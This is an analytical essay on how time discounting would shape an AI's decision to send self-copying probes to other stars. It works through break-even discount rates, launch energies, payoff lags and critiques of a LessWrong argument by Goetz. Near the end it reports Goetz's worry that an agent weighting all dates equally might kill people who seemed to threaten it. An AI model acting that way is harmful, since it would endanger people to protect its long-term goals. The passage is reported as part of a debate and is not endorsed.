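# Time discounting and the delayed returns of interstellar expansion

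## Discounting and the delay of returns from other stars

Time discounting means giving a benefit or harm less weight the later it arrives. A person who would rather have $100 today than $110 next year is discounting, and so is a government that gives a flood in 2100 less weight than the same flood now. Discounting hardly affects choices whose results arrive within days, but it can decide a choice by itself when the results take centuries. Few investments would take longer to produce returns than a spacecraft sent to another star.

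Suppose an artificial intelligence controls the industry of a solar system. It can spend some energy now on a probe, a machine that flies to a neighbouring star, builds copies of itself and whatever factories or computers the AI wants there, and starts to collect the star's light. A star gives off far more energy than the flight would use, so an AI that valued a benefit equally whenever it came would have little reason not to send the probe. But the returns begin decades after launch at best, or millennia after launch for more distant stars. The same energy could be useful at home in the meantime, so whether the AI sends the probe depends on how steeply it discounts future benefits.

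How steeply AIs discount the future bears on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that other civilizations have had ample time to fill the galaxy and yet astronomers see no trace of any. Hanson (1998), in *The Great Filter*, explained why this is surprising: life on Earth has spread into every niche it could reach, colonists would visibly alter the stars and asteroid belts they used, and a few colonists would be enough even if most of their kind stayed at home. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that once machines design, build, launch and repair probes, the cost falls so far that even the absence of small, quiet probes needs an explanation. Steep discounting would provide one, because AIs could be common and the sky still quiet if nearly all of them were too impatient to expand. People were already debating this idea in 1996 on the Extropians mailing list,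 a forum for technological futurists. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) suggests a different motive for not expanding: the paradox arises only if old societies or "super-AIs" expand exhaustively, and cooperative ones with little use for more matter might not. However, Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, point out that high discount rates may stop civilizations from attempting long projects, which would leave only the patient ones acting on the largest scales. A single patient AI could then expand visibly, however many others were impatient.

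### Present value

An agent's discount function gives the weight it puts on a benefit at each possible delay. The discount rate, r, is the proportional rate at which that weight falls per year. If r stays constant, the weight after t years is e^(−rt). Multiplying a benefit by its weight gives its present value, the amount that the agent would find equally good if it came now. If a benefit arrives in instalments, as the output of a distant solar collector would, the agent multiplies each instalment by the weight for its delay and adds the results.

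Take 100 units of energy that will arrive in 50 years. At 1% a year their present value is about 61 units, at 3% about 22, and at 10% about 0.7. An AI with the 10% rate would therefore refuse to give up a single unit today for a hundred units half a century on. The rate and the delay enter only through their product, so doubling the wait does exactly as much damage as doubling the rate. It can help to think in halving times: the weight halves every 69 years at 1%, every 23 years at 3% and every 7 years at 10%. (Economists often compound once a year instead, with weight 1/(1+r)^t. At 10% that leaves 0.85 units in place of 0.67, a difference too small to matter here.)

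Logic does not require an agent to discount in this way. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, trace the standard model to a five-page article that the economist Paul Samuelson published in 1937. Earlier writers had explained saving and spending by a mixture of motives, including self-restraint, concern for one's heirs, the uncertainty of life and difficulty imagining future wants. Samuelson combined all of these into a single parameter. He also called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximize a discounted sum of this form. The model spread anyway, largely because it was simple and looked like the familiar formula for compound interest.

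### Impatience, risk and the market rate

Combining the motives into one number hides the differences between them, because people use the word "discounting" for at least three things. Pure time preference is caring less about a benefit only because it comes later. Allowance for risk is valuing a benefit less because it may never come. The market rate of return is what the same resources would earn in another investment. The distinction matters for a probe because a safer galaxy would reduce the allowance for risk and a stagnant home economy would reduce the market return, but neither would change pure time preference.

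Risk can produce the same discounting as impatience. If an AI faces a constant yearly chance h of losing the expected benefit (the hazard rate), the benefit survives for t years with probability e^(−ht), which is the same exponential weight with h in place of r. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011), a mathematical study of discounting in artificial agents, gives this as one justification for a constant rate, assuming that the agent dies with a fixed probability at every step and does not care what happens afterwards. An AI that wanted the distant star put to use even after its own destruction would have reason to discount only for the risk of losing the probe or what the probe built. Sandberg and colleagues expect the hazard to be small, since a mature, expanding civilization has probably reduced the threats to its existence to a minimum. This is a conjecture about civilizations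 nobody has observed, but it implies that a risk-based explanation of the quiet sky would need danger that persists.

The market rate works differently again, because it reflects the opportunity cost of a probe, meaning what the AI gives up by launching it. Suppose a probe uses 30 units and returns 100 units in 50 years, while investments at home grow at 3% a year. Even an AI with no impatience and no fear of loss should decline to launch it, because the 30 units would become about 134 at home. Greaves, in *Discounting for climate change*, separates two questions: whether a project is better than consuming the resources now, and whether it is better than the best alternative investment. A probe could be better than immediate consumption but still worse than another investment.

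The return an agent demands depends on more than its impatience. The Ramsey equation, which economists use to evaluate long-term public projects, sets the required return at r = δ + ηg. Here δ is pure time preference, g is the growth rate of consumption, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Greaves compares the inputs that different economists chose for climate policy. Nicholas Stern's 2007 review used a δ of 0.1%, growth of 1.3% and an η of 1, which gives 1.4% a year. William Nordhaus used a δ of 1%, growth of 2% and an η of 2, which gives 5%. So four of Nordhaus's five percentage points come from the expectation that future people will be richer, and only one from impatience. A hundred units due in 50 years are worth about 50 today on Stern's figures and about 8 on Nordhaus's. An AI that valued its billionth unit of energy as much as its first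 would have an η of zero, so the growth term would drop out of its Ramsey equation, but it would still face the opportunity cost.

Studies of human choices rarely separate these things. Frederick and colleagues describe one in which respondents imagined that a "financially solid" institute owed them money but was temporarily short of funds, and said how much compensation they would want for waiting. Their answers implied discount rates of 9% to 60% a year. But the respondents had lived through three-digit inflation, might reasonably have doubted the institute, and could have invested the money elsewhere, so their answers might reflect no pure time preference. In another experiment, 82% of people preferred 100 florins immediately to 110 florins in a month. When each option became a 50% chance of the same sum, only 39% preferred the earlier one. Very high human discount rates are therefore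 poor evidence of very high impatience, and an unreliable basis for guessing how impatient an AI would be.

### The rabbits

A thought experiment from the literature on discounting isolates pure time preference from risk and market returns. Someone seals plants and rabbits into a self-sufficient habitat, puts the rabbits into suspended animation, and launches the habitat out of the solar system on an automated craft that will never come back or affect anyone at home. On a preset date the craft wakes the rabbits, which live happily for a while and then die. Does it matter whether that date is 5 years away or 50?

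Suppose the craft is equally reliable in both cases. The rabbits do not experience the wait, nobody can reinvest their happiness at a profit, and a happy rabbit is not worth less when people grow richer. Anyone who still prefers the earlier date prefers it only because it is earlier. With a pure time preference of 3% a year, the weights are 0.86 at 5 years and 0.22 at 50, so waking the rabbits after 5 years is worth almost four times as much as giving the same rabbits the same lives after 50.

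Most people would probably find that strange, and it gets stranger further into the future. At the same 3%, waking the rabbits in 1,000,000 years is worth about a thousand times as much as waking them in 1,000,230 years, because a constant rate discounts a 230-year delay by the same factor whenever it occurs. An agent with this preference would sacrifice all but about one in every thousand rabbits to avoid lengthening the wait by 0.023%. This is good evidence that a constant 3% rate does not describe how humans value the distant future. It doesn't rule out an AI with such a preference, since an AI need not share the human reaction.

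An AI that wants things to happen at the other star, and doesn't need anything shipped home, resembles the person launching the rabbits. It can still worry about accidents and about other uses for its energy. Once it has accounted for those, only pure time preference can make the delay a reason against launching.

### The shape of the discount function

Exponential discounting uses a constant rate r, so a return t years away has weight e^(−rt). Each extra year of delay removes the same fraction of the remaining weight, whether it is the first year or the millionth.

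Hyperbolic discounting applies a rate that falls with the delay. For example, if a return after t years has weight 1/(1+kt), the discount rate at that delay is k/(1+kt), so each further year of waiting reduces the weight by a smaller proportion than the year before.

For interstellar projects, the shape of the discount curve can matter more than the starting rate. If r and k are both 3% a year, the two agents are equally impatient about tomorrow. For 100 units due in 50 years, the exponential agent would give 22 units now and the hyperbolic agent 40. For 100 units due in 1,000 years, the exponential agent would give about a hundred-billionth of a unit and the hyperbolic agent about 3 units.

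There is some evidence that people discount hyperbolically. In an experiment by the economist Richard Thaler, described in a review by Frederick and colleagues, the median respondent wanted $20 in a month, $50 in a year or $100 in ten years in place of $15 now, which implies yearly rates of 345%, 120% and 19%. But when Frederick and colleagues set aside studies with horizons of a year or less, they found no further decline in rates as the horizon lengthened. Human data therefore give little support for assuming that hyperbolic discounting extends over the centuries that interstellar travel involves. How an artificial agent discounts the future is partly a design decision. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026), a paper on AI systems that learn from rewards, argues that a constant discount factor can be too restrictive to describe an agent's preferences, and that learning methods should also support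 other discount functions.

A discount function also needs a reference date, the moment from which the agent counts the delay. A moving reference date, which Lattimore and Hutter call "sliding", is always the agent's present: in 2100 it counts from 2100, and in 2150 from 2150. With a fixed reference date, the weight on the year 2200 is the same whenever the agent consults it. Two of Lattimore and Hutter's examples can be applied to a probe that takes 50 years to start producing returns. An AI that always cares only about the next 30 years would never see value in launching it. An AI that cares only about what happens before 2200 would launch it in 2100 but not in 2160. Under exponential discounting at a single rate, an agent ranks future options the same way with either kind of reference date. This is not true of most other discount functions, and with a moving date they can lead an agent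 to abandon its own plans (the problem of time consistency).

### How long the returns take

The payoff lag, T, is the time from the launch until the returns begin. It has up to three parts:

- the outbound journey, which is the distance divided by the probe's speed
- construction at the destination, until the new equipment produces something the AI values
- the trip home for the product, at the speed of light if it is information and at the speed of a spacecraft if it is cargo

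Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, is 4.25 light-years away, according to NASA. A probe that took 20 years to build and flew at a tenth of the speed of light would travel for 42.5 years, and its signal would take another 4.25 years to come back, so the first results would reach home about 67 years after construction began. Cargo returning at the probe's speed would arrive after 105 years. At a discount rate of 3% a year, each unit of value has a present value of 0.13 if it returns as a signal and 0.04 if it returns as cargo. An AI that discounts exponentially at a positive rate therefore has a reason to seek discoveries and designs from its colonies before matter.

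Whether the return trip counts toward the delay depends on the AI's goals. Sandberg and colleagues distinguish values that require contact, such as knowledge shared across a whole civilization, from values that a colony can realize locally, such as the happiness of its inhabitants. If the values are local, the delay for Proxima ends when construction does, after 62.5 years in this example. Excluding the return trip shortens the delay only slightly at short range, but much more when cargo is slow or distances are great.

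Distances grow quickly beyond the nearest stars. Scientific American gives 26,000 light-years to the centre of the Milky Way, some 120,000 across its disk and 2.5 million to Andromeda, the nearest big galaxy. The table shows the wait for a first signal home, excluding construction time, for a probe travelling at the physical limit, the speed of light, and for one travelling at a tenth of that speed.

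| Distance | Light-years | Shortest possible wait (years) | Wait with a probe at 10% of light speed (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| To Proxima Centauri | 4.25 | 8.5 | 47 |
| To the centre of the Milky Way | 26,000 | 52,000 | 286,000 |
| Across the Milky Way | 120,000 | 240,000 | 1.3 million |
| To Andromeda | 2.5 million | 5 million | 27.5 million |

Better engines cannot shorten the wait below the values in the third column. At a constant discount rate of 1% a year, which most investors would consider very patient, the weight on a signal that arrives from the galactic centre after 286,000 years has more than 1,200 zeros between the decimal point and the first nonzero digit. The whole output of the galaxy could not make up for that, so an AI with this rate would never launch a probe for the galactic centre alone. The same AI would still value each unit returned from Proxima after 47 years at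 0.63 of a unit today.

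## The break-even discount rate for a single mission

An AI should launch a probe if its discount rate is below the mission's break-even rate, and not if it is above. The break-even rate is the one at which the mission's discounted returns equal the value of the resources it uses. A long delay doesn't settle the question by itself, because a large enough return can make up for the wait.

Suppose a mission costs C at launch and, after a payoff lag of T years, yields F per year indefinitely. On the day the flow starts, an endless income of F per year is worth F/r. At 5% a year, for example, it is worth 20 years of output. At launch that day is still T years away, so the present value of the flow is (F/r)e^(−rT), and the mission pays if

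(F/r)e^(−rT) > C.

Setting the two sides equal, multiplying by r and taking logarithms gives the break-even condition:

rT + ln r = ln(F/C).

No simple algebra isolates r, but trial and error finds it quickly. Here r combines impatience, yearly risk and the return available at home.

Most of a star's lifetime output comes far too late to matter to an AI with any ordinary discount rate. At 3% a year, all of the star's future output is worth the same as 33 years of output received all at once on the day collection starts. A star like the Sun shines for roughly 10 billion years, so at that rate, counting its lifetime output as if it arrived immediately would overstate the payoff by a factor of about 300 million.

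### What a launch costs

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, calculated what it would take to send self-copying machines to every galaxy within reach. They assumed a 30-gram machine, partly because a one-gram acorn can build a large solar-powered structure that produces more acorns. A fixed launcher, such as a long electromagnetic gun or a laser, would bring the probe up to speed, but the probe would need its own fuel to stop. That fuel makes up nearly all of the probe's mass. The table gives figures for three fast probes from their paper and a slow one from *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*.

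| Probe | Speed (share of light speed) | Kinetic energy (joules) |
|---|---|---|
| 35 tonnes, braking by nuclear fission | 50% | 4.9 × 10^20 |
| 15 tonnes, braking by nuclear fusion | 80% | 9.0 × 10^20 |
| 5 kg, braking with antimatter | 99% | 2.7 × 10^18 |
| 10 kg, braking method not specified | 1% | 4.5 × 10^13 |

Armstrong and Sandberg also consider a 1 kg probe with no braking rocket. It suits only very distant galaxies, where the expansion of the universe would slow it down. Their table lists its energy as 5.47 × 10^18 J, which is ten times too high for that mass and speed, but the table's total is based on the correct figure.

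In 2026, Universe Today's *The Rise of Space AI Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* described 4.5 × 10^13 J as roughly the energy needed to send the slow probe. In the original paper, this figure is only the probe's kinetic energy and excludes launcher losses, the energy to build the probe and any fuel for stopping. These omissions are probably not a serious problem for the energy estimate. Stopping from 1% of light speed with the fission rocket that Armstrong and Sandberg describe would add about 30% to the mass, and a launcher that wasted half its energy would then double the total energy, to about 1.2 × 10^14 J.

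A reasonable value for C is 5.5 × 10^18 J, about three and a half days of humanity's energy use in 2019. A launcher with the 50% efficiency that Armstrong and Sandberg assume would use this much energy to launch the 5 kg antimatter probe (making the antimatter would add about 8%). This value excludes the research needed to design such a probe and the industry needed to launch it, so it applies to an AI that already has both.

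### The break-even rates

Armstrong and Sandberg put the Sun's output at 3.8 × 10^26 watts, or 1.2 × 10^34 J a year. If a probe eventually captured all the output of a similar star, one year's return would be about 2 × 10^15 times the energy used to launch it. The table below gives the break-even discount rate for five payoff lags, with the launch energy held fixed. These rates were calculated for this report, not taken from published estimates.

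| Payoff lag T (years) | A mission with roughly this lag | Break-even rate per year | Time for the weight on a benefit to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Nearest stars at almost light speed, with about 4 years of construction | 2.6 | 3 months |
| 50 | The same journey, with about 40 years of construction | 0.71 | 1 year |
| 1,000 | A star 90 light-years away, at 10% of light speed | 0.039 | 18 years |
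| 100,000 | A star 50,000 light-years away, at almost light speed | 0.00043 | 1,600 years |
| 5 million | A star in Andromeda, at almost light speed | 0.0000094 | 74,000 years |

At a discount rate of 0.71, or 71% a year, an AI would care only half as much about each year as about the one before it, and a mission with a 50-year lag would still roughly break even. Investors on Earth usually hope for returns of 3% to 10% a year. At a 10% discount rate, returns that start after 50 years are worth about 150 trillion times the cost of the launch, while returns that start after 500 years are worth a few millionths of it.

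It can be more useful to fix the rate and ask how long the AI would wait. With the same costs and returns, the longest acceptable lag is about 380 years at 10%, 1,300 years at 3% and 4,000 years at 1%. Suppose the probe flies at 10% of light speed, construction takes 20 years and the product comes home as a signal. The AI would then send missions to stars up to about 32, 116 and 361 light-years away respectively. So ordinary market rates wouldn't keep such an AI at home. They would limit how far it sent any one probe. (Whether colonies would send probes further is a separate matter.)

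Even for the nearest stars, the break-even rate depends heavily on speed. At 10% of light speed, the 67-year lag for Proxima gives a break-even rate of 54%. At 1% of light speed, the lag grows to 449 years and the rate falls to 8.4%. These figures assume that the probe captures the whole output of a Sun-like star. If it collected only as much sunlight as falls on the Earth, about 5.5 × 10^24 J a year, the rates would be 23% for the faster probe and 3.8% for the slower one. The faster mission looks worthwhile at any normal interest rate, while the slower one needs a fairly patient sender or a very large collector.

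Time passes more slowly on board a probe travelling near light speed. At 99% of light speed, a journey to Proxima takes 4.3 years by clocks at home and about seven months by the probe's own clock. In *The Theory of Interstellar Trade*, Krugman (2010) argues that an investor should discount by the clock at home. The article was written in 1978 as a joke about economics, but this argument is serious. Discounting allows for what the investor could have earned otherwise, and a bond bought at home matures in home time however slowly the ship's clocks run. The argument covers only opportunity cost, so it doesn't show how a mind on board with a pure time preference would feel about the trip.

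Ceyssens, Driesen and colleagues (2011) did a similar calculation in *Organizing and financing interstellar space projects* and reached the opposite conclusion. They found that a project that pays after 1,000 years, with a capital cost of 1% a year, would have to return 20,959 times the initial investment, and concluded that commercial investors would almost certainly refuse. Their arithmetic is correct, but they assumed a much smaller return. They considered a trillion-dollar probe or a twenty-trillion-dollar colony ship that could send home only signals for centuries, and they doubted that the signals would earn much. With the star-sized returns assumed in the table, the same 1% rate and 1,000-year lag leave a present value of about ten trillion times the cost. The conclusion therefore depends on whether a colony could return anything close to a star's worth of value.

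### Why delay matters more than cost

The break-even rate is proportional to the logarithm of the payoff ratio F/C and inversely proportional to the lag. With a 50-year lag, raising the cost a millionfold lowers the rate from 71% to about 45%. Doubling the lag to 100 years at the original cost lowers it to 36%.

A much heavier machine shows how launch energy and delay affect the break-even rate. Armstrong and Sandberg's upper limit for the self-copying part of a probe is 500 tonnes, from a conservative 1980 design by Robert Freitas. If fission rockets had to stop a machine that size from half the speed of light, the kinetic energy at launch would be about 8 × 10^27 J. That is over a billion times the launch energy used in the table, though the Sun gives off that much in 21 seconds. With a 50-year lag, the mission would still break even at 31% a year. But Freitas's machine would need 500 years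 to copy itself, mainly because it gathered fuel slowly. If returns had to wait for one copying cycle, the break-even rate would fall to about 3%.

The break-even discount rate weakens the common objection that interstellar expansion would cost too much. *Against the Empire* (2008) argues that expansion is unlikely ever to be cheap under known physics, and that it is unclear whether colonization would be profitable. But for a nearby star, cost alone would change the decision only if it were extremely high. The paper's argument is stronger for stars that are already occupied, where a colonizer would have to fight. A war could cost far more than the flight, and could also delay or prevent the returns.

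Uncertain success lowers the break-even rate, much as a higher cost does. If a probe has a 1% chance of working, the expected return is 1% of F and the break-even rate at 50 years is 62%. Sending more probes can also compensate for failures. Armstrong and Sandberg allow 40 probes for each of the most distant galaxies to be reasonably sure that one survives collisions with dust, and two for each target of their slower designs. They consider their dust assumptions among the weakest parts of the plan, and there is more dust within galaxies than between them.

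The risk seems manageable at lower speeds. Hippke, Leyland and Learned (2017), in *Interstellar communication. VII. Benchmarking inscribed matter probes*, estimate that a small data-carrying probe travelling at 10% of light speed would need a front shield just over a centimetre thick to reach the nearest stars. Sending extra probes would not help if they all shared a design fault that only showed up on arrival. A danger that recurs every year is also worse than a one-time risk at the start, because it adds directly to r.

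### Capturing the star's output

The table assumes that the colony captures practically all of its star's light. Armstrong and Sandberg imagine doing this with a Dyson swarm, a vast number of separate collectors orbiting the star. In their model of our own solar system, machines start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury, use the energy to mine the planet, and turn the material into more collectors. Each five-year round provides more power for the next. The machines finish dismantling Mercury after 31 years, removing most of its mass in the last four. A 30-gram machine arriving at a new star would first have to build the equivalent of the initial square kilometre of panels, so 40 years of construction seems a reasonable guess if everything works.

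*Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* (2021) proposes a more modest design, with more than 5.5 billion satellites orbiting Mars. The swarm would match humanity's 2019 power consumption of 18.35 terawatts within fifty years of starting construction. The paper also gives it an efficiency of 0.74 to 2.77% of the Sun's output, but both figures can't describe the power delivered, since 18.35 terawatts is only about one part in 20 trillion of that output. Even with the smaller figure, there is still a case for a mission to a nearby star. A colony producing 18.35 terawatts from year 50 would break even at a discount rate of 13% a year, or 0.9% with a lag of 1,000 years.

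Collisions could prevent a dense swarm from lasting. *Ground to Dust* (2025) points out that covering a star in every direction takes an astronomical number of elements, whatever their size. *Stellar engines and Dyson bubbles can be stable* (2026) also says orbiting reflectors are likely to be prone to collisions, but suggests that stacking their orbits in parallel planes could make collisions less frequent. The more impatient an AI is, the less it would lose if the swarm were short-lived. At a discount rate of 71%, the first five years of output are worth 97% as much as output that never ends.

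A civilization might also not want to capture much of the star. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* predicts small probes that use few local resources and serve mainly as backups. In the paper, a backup is worthwhile if pV > c, where p is the chance per billion years of a disaster that would destroy the civilization without a backup, V is the value of the civilization's survival, and c is the backup's cost as a share of the civilization's energy budget. This test has no discount rate and no payoff lag, so a backup that protects mostly the distant future passes far too easily.

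If the chance of disaster is 50% per billion years, the discount rate is 3%, and a slow backup is ready after 445 years, the present value of the protection is about 3 × 10^−14 of V, assuming a disaster would destroy V whenever it came. Under the undiscounted test, the protection would be worth half of V. Suppose V is 33 years of the civilization's energy, the most that a steady income can be worth at 3%. A civilization with a whole star's output should still send the 10 kg probe, because the launch would use a tiny fraction of the energy the protection is worth. A civilization running on 10^17 watts, about the power of the sunlight reaching the Earth, should not, because the launch would use roughly forty times the energy the protection is worth.

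### What can come home

An AI that wants a return from the colony can use only what the colony sends home. Information is the obvious return to send, because signals arrive sooner than cargo.

Small probes could send little data. Hippke (2017), in *Interstellar communication. I. Maximized data rate for lightweight space-probes*, calculates that a one-metre transmitter at Alpha Centauri could send about one bit per second for each watt of power to a 39-metre telescope on Earth. *Engineering an Interstellar Communications Network by Deploying Relay Probes* (2022) also finds rates low enough to limit how much a probe could report. A colony with large equipment could send far more. At Hippke's rate, a gigawatt transmitter would send about a gigabit per second, and a colony could easily get a gigawatt from its star. *Interstellar communication. III. Optimal frequency to maximize data rate* (2017)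 describes how focusing the beam with the Sun's gravity could also raise the rate, letting two one-metre probes exchange about 10 megabits per second with only about a watt of power.

The number of bits is a poor measure of their value. A colony could use a year of a star's output to search for a better computer design, then need only a few minutes to transmit the result home. The AI at home would save the energy it would have used on the same search. If it would otherwise have used 1% of its own star's output on such work, and the colony could do all of it from year 50, the mission would break even at a discount rate of 62% a year.

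A colony near Proxima is most useful for research that divides into independent parts, since it can test a million designs without consulting anyone at home. It is much less useful when each step depends on results from home, because each question and its answer take eight and a half years. The AI at home might also solve the problem first. I think this makes the value of information the most uncertain number in the calculation, much more so than the energy needed for launch.

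Matter is harder to send. Launching a kilogram of fusion fuel at 10% of light speed takes 4.5 × 10^14 J, more than the 3.4 × 10^14 J or so that it holds on Armstrong and Sandberg's figures. At 1% of light speed the fuel holds 75 times its launch energy, but the trip from Proxima takes 425 years. The colony could still send fuel at a loss, since it has a star to draw on and the AI at home doesn't have to supply the energy. Compact and valuable cargo would make more sense than fuel. Hippke and colleagues show that data stored in matter can be very efficient to ship, at around 10^11 bits per joule at 10% of light speed. Slower carriers deliver more bits per joule but take longer to arrive.

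Discounting sets the best compromise between speed and energy. Launch energy grows with the square of the speed v, so the mass that each joule can send is proportional to 1/v². A journey over distance d reduces its value by e^(−rd/v). The product of the two is greatest when v = rd/2, which means that the cargo should take 2/r years to arrive, whatever the distance. At 3% a year that is 67 years, or about 6% of light speed from Proxima. At 71% it would be less than three years, which is faster than light from Proxima, so a very impatient AI would do best to rely on signals. (The formula ignores relativity and counts no cost except energy.)

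The AI could also send passengers, including a copy of itself, who would use the star's output there without waiting for a return journey. Ceyssens and colleagues consider selling places to human settlers, but expect that only a few rich risk-takers would pay before centuries of scouting and preparation. Software would be easier to carry and could be paused during the flight. The AI would have to decide whether a copy's enjoyment of the new star counts as a return to itself.

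### Securing the returns

The sender gets no return if the colony keeps everything. Once a probe has built its own industry several light-years away, the sender can't easily force it to send anything back. A human investor would want a contract that a court could enforce, but an AI would more likely build a probe with the lasting goal of sending the results home.

Armstrong and Sandberg think this kind of control is possible, and suggest that a single decision-maker could set the programming of its probes and that the programming might never change. They also favour sending probes directly to distant targets over spreading in many short steps, which would leave fewer generations of copies in which goals could drift. But this assumes that a powerful machine can be kept faithful for centuries. Even a very patient sender would have good reason to hesitate if it doubted this.

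A mission can break even when the sender receives only a small fraction of the return. One per cent of a star's output from year 50 is enough at a discount rate of 62% a year, and a millionth is enough at 45%. If the colony sends nothing back, the mission has no value at any discount rate to a sender that cares only about home.

A colony might instead become an independent trading partner. Everyone at home could then buy its discoveries, including those who had paid nothing towards the launch. If a million equal parties shared the benefits, each would still gain far more than the launch cost, but each would gain slightly more if somebody else paid, so they might all wait. A large government could solve this by paying for the launch itself, or a party that wanted to travel to the new star might pay. A singleton, meaning a single decision-maker with no rivals in its domain, would not have this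 problem because nobody else would share the benefit.

The sender must also keep its claim at home for as long as the mission lasts. If it expects taxes or occasional revolutions to take an average of 2% of its holdings each year, it must discount the returns by at least 2% a year, even if it is perfectly patient. That rate would hardly affect a mission with a 50-year lag, but it would use up about half of the margin for a mission with a 1,000-year lag and a break-even rate of 3.9%.

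## From one star to a galaxy

The break-even formula treats each star as a separate investment, and a galaxy holds billions of stars. Phil Goetz argued in *Rationalists don’t care about the future*, a 2011 post on the discussion site LessWrong, that even with that many stars available, an agent that maximizes its total expected value and discounts exponentially "need not even consider expansion beyond our planet". He was warning that people might not want to put such an agent in charge of the universe.

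### Goetz's argument

Goetz chose most of his assumptions to make expansion look as attractive as possible:

1. Technology has reached its physical limits, so the agent gets the most value it can from each star almost at once. The value of a star cannot keep growing after that.
2. The agent spreads out from the centre of the galaxy in every direction at the speed of light.
3. The galaxy is a flat disc of 100 billion stars with a radius of 50,000 light-years. The stars are densest at the centre and thin out steadily towards the edge.
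4. The value produced each year is proportional to the number of stars the agent holds, and the stars never run out.
5. The weight on future value halves every ten years. Goetz took this figure from investment returns, which he said double an investor's money in roughly that time.

With these assumptions the agent holds about 120t² stars after t years. (Correcting for the thinning of the stars would lower the discounted total by less than 0.1%.) A halving time of ten years means a discount rate, a, of 0.0693, or about 6.9% per year. So the present value of what the agent produces in year t is proportional to t²e^(−at).

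Doubling t multiplies t² by four but squares the weight, so a weight of a thousandth becomes a millionth. Discounting therefore eventually outweighs the growth in holdings, as this part of the argument correctly claims. The same would be true if the agent expanded through three-dimensional space and its holdings grew as t³, because exponential decay eventually outpaces any polynomial growth, which is growth that follows a fixed power of time.

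### Checking the arithmetic

Goetz went further and said that nearly all the value comes in the first ten years. To check this, add up t²e^(−at) from the start to year T:

(2/a³) × [1 − e^(−aT)(1 + aT + (aT)²/2)].

Over all time, the bracket equals 1 and the total is 2/a³, or about 6,006, which matches Goetz's figure. For the first ten years, aT is 0.693, the bracket is 0.033 and the total is about 200. About 96.7% of the value therefore comes after the first decade.

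Goetz's post reverses these shares. It gives 5,805 as the value of the first ten years, but that is the value of everything after year ten. He seems to have evaluated the integral's formula at year ten and forgotten to subtract the result from its value at year zero. A reader, Dreaded_Anomaly, had already found a different error in the integral, which Goetz corrected. A commenter then used several programs to calculate the correct totals, getting 24,008 for the first decade and 720,667 for all time. These totals are 120 times the figures above because they include the number of stars. Goetz replied that this result failed a sanity check because, if the weight halves every ten years, about half of the value should come in the first ten.

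That would be true if the agent always held the same number of stars. But its holdings quadruple between year 10 and year 20 while the weight only halves, so year 20 is worth twice as much as year 10.

| Year | Stars held (year 10 = 1) | Weight | Present value of the year's output (year 10 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 20 | 4 | 1/4 | 2 |
| 30 | 9 | 1/8 | 2.25 |
| 50 | 25 | 1/32 | 1.6 |
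| 100 | 100 | 1/1,024 | 0.2 |
| 200 | 400 | 1/1,048,576 | 0.0008 |

Half of the total value comes by year 39, and 99% by year 121. So the far future still hardly matters to this agent, but its horizon is about a century rather than a decade. Expanding through a sphere would move the halfway point only to year 53.

Goetz also considered an agent that thinks a hundred times faster than a human and discounts by its own subjective time. He correctly calculated that, for that agent, all but about 2 × 10^−27 of the value comes in the first ten years.

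### How fast a sphere can grow

An agent that expands at a constant speed adds more space each year than the year before, but this space is a shrinking fraction of what it already holds. If the speed is v, the volume after t years is (4/3)πv³t³ and the yearly increase is 4πv³t². Dividing the increase by the volume gives a growth rate of 3/t a year. The speed cancels out, so a slow expansion grows by the same percentage as a fast one of the same age, though it is smaller.

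| Years since expansion began | Growth in volume per year | Further years needed to double the volume |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 26 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 260 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 260,000 |

Within the Milky Way, the annual growth rate would slow from 3/t to 2/t, where t is the number of years since the start, once the sphere was wider than the disc is thick. In either case, growth eventually falls below an agent's constant discount rate, r. For a sphere, this happens 3/r years after the start, which is a century at 3% a year.

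Writers on population growth reached the same limit by asking how long a civilization could keep growing at a fixed rate if it needed new territory to do so. It could continue until its frontier moved at the speed of light, which happens at a radius of 3/g light-years for a growth rate of g. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) describes a 2002 calculation by McInnes, who called this boundary the "light cage". For 1% growth he put it at 300 light-years, which a civilization starting with one Earth-sized sphere would reach after 8,000 years. Both numbers agree with the formula. *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2018) uses growth rates of 0.87% to 1.23% and gets about 230 to 330 light-years, also close to the formula's results. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential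 Growth* (2026) applies the same reasoning to energy use and calls the boundary the "Asimov Limit".

According to *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014), McInnes expected a civilization that reached the light cage either to collapse or to agree to limit its growth. Neither is necessary for an AI that can make fewer copies of itself.

Self-copying probes can't escape the limit by multiplying faster. In *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, Vallstrom imagines colonies spreading along a line. However many offspring each colony has, on average only one will find an empty place, because the rest arrive at places that are already occupied.

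### Replies to Goetz

Many replies to Goetz's post attacked the discount rate. He had taken it from investment returns, but one commenter pointed out that investors might value the distant future for its own sake and still prefer early payments, because they can reinvest the money. Their behaviour would look like impatience until the good investments ran out.

Another commenter pointed out that Goetz's own physics limits how long such returns can last. I find this the most damaging reply. If value per star is fixed and territory grows at a yearly rate of 3/t after t years, an economy that depends on new territory can't grow at 6.9% a year for longer than about 43 years. Yet Goetz applied the 6.9% rate forever. An agent could still discount at that rate as a pure time preference, but market returns wouldn't be evidence for it.

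Others said that an agent could just use another discount function. One said that rational agents "get to care about whatever the hell they want". Goetz considered this too easy, because he believed that exponential discounting was the only consistent kind. But that holds only if an agent always counts delay from its own present. As a commenter replied, an agent could count from a fixed date instead, or might rewrite itself to do so. Giving all dates equal weight is also consistent. Goetz objected to equal weights on practical grounds, arguing that the distant future would then overwhelm the present, and that such an agent might kill most people alive today if they seemed to threaten it.

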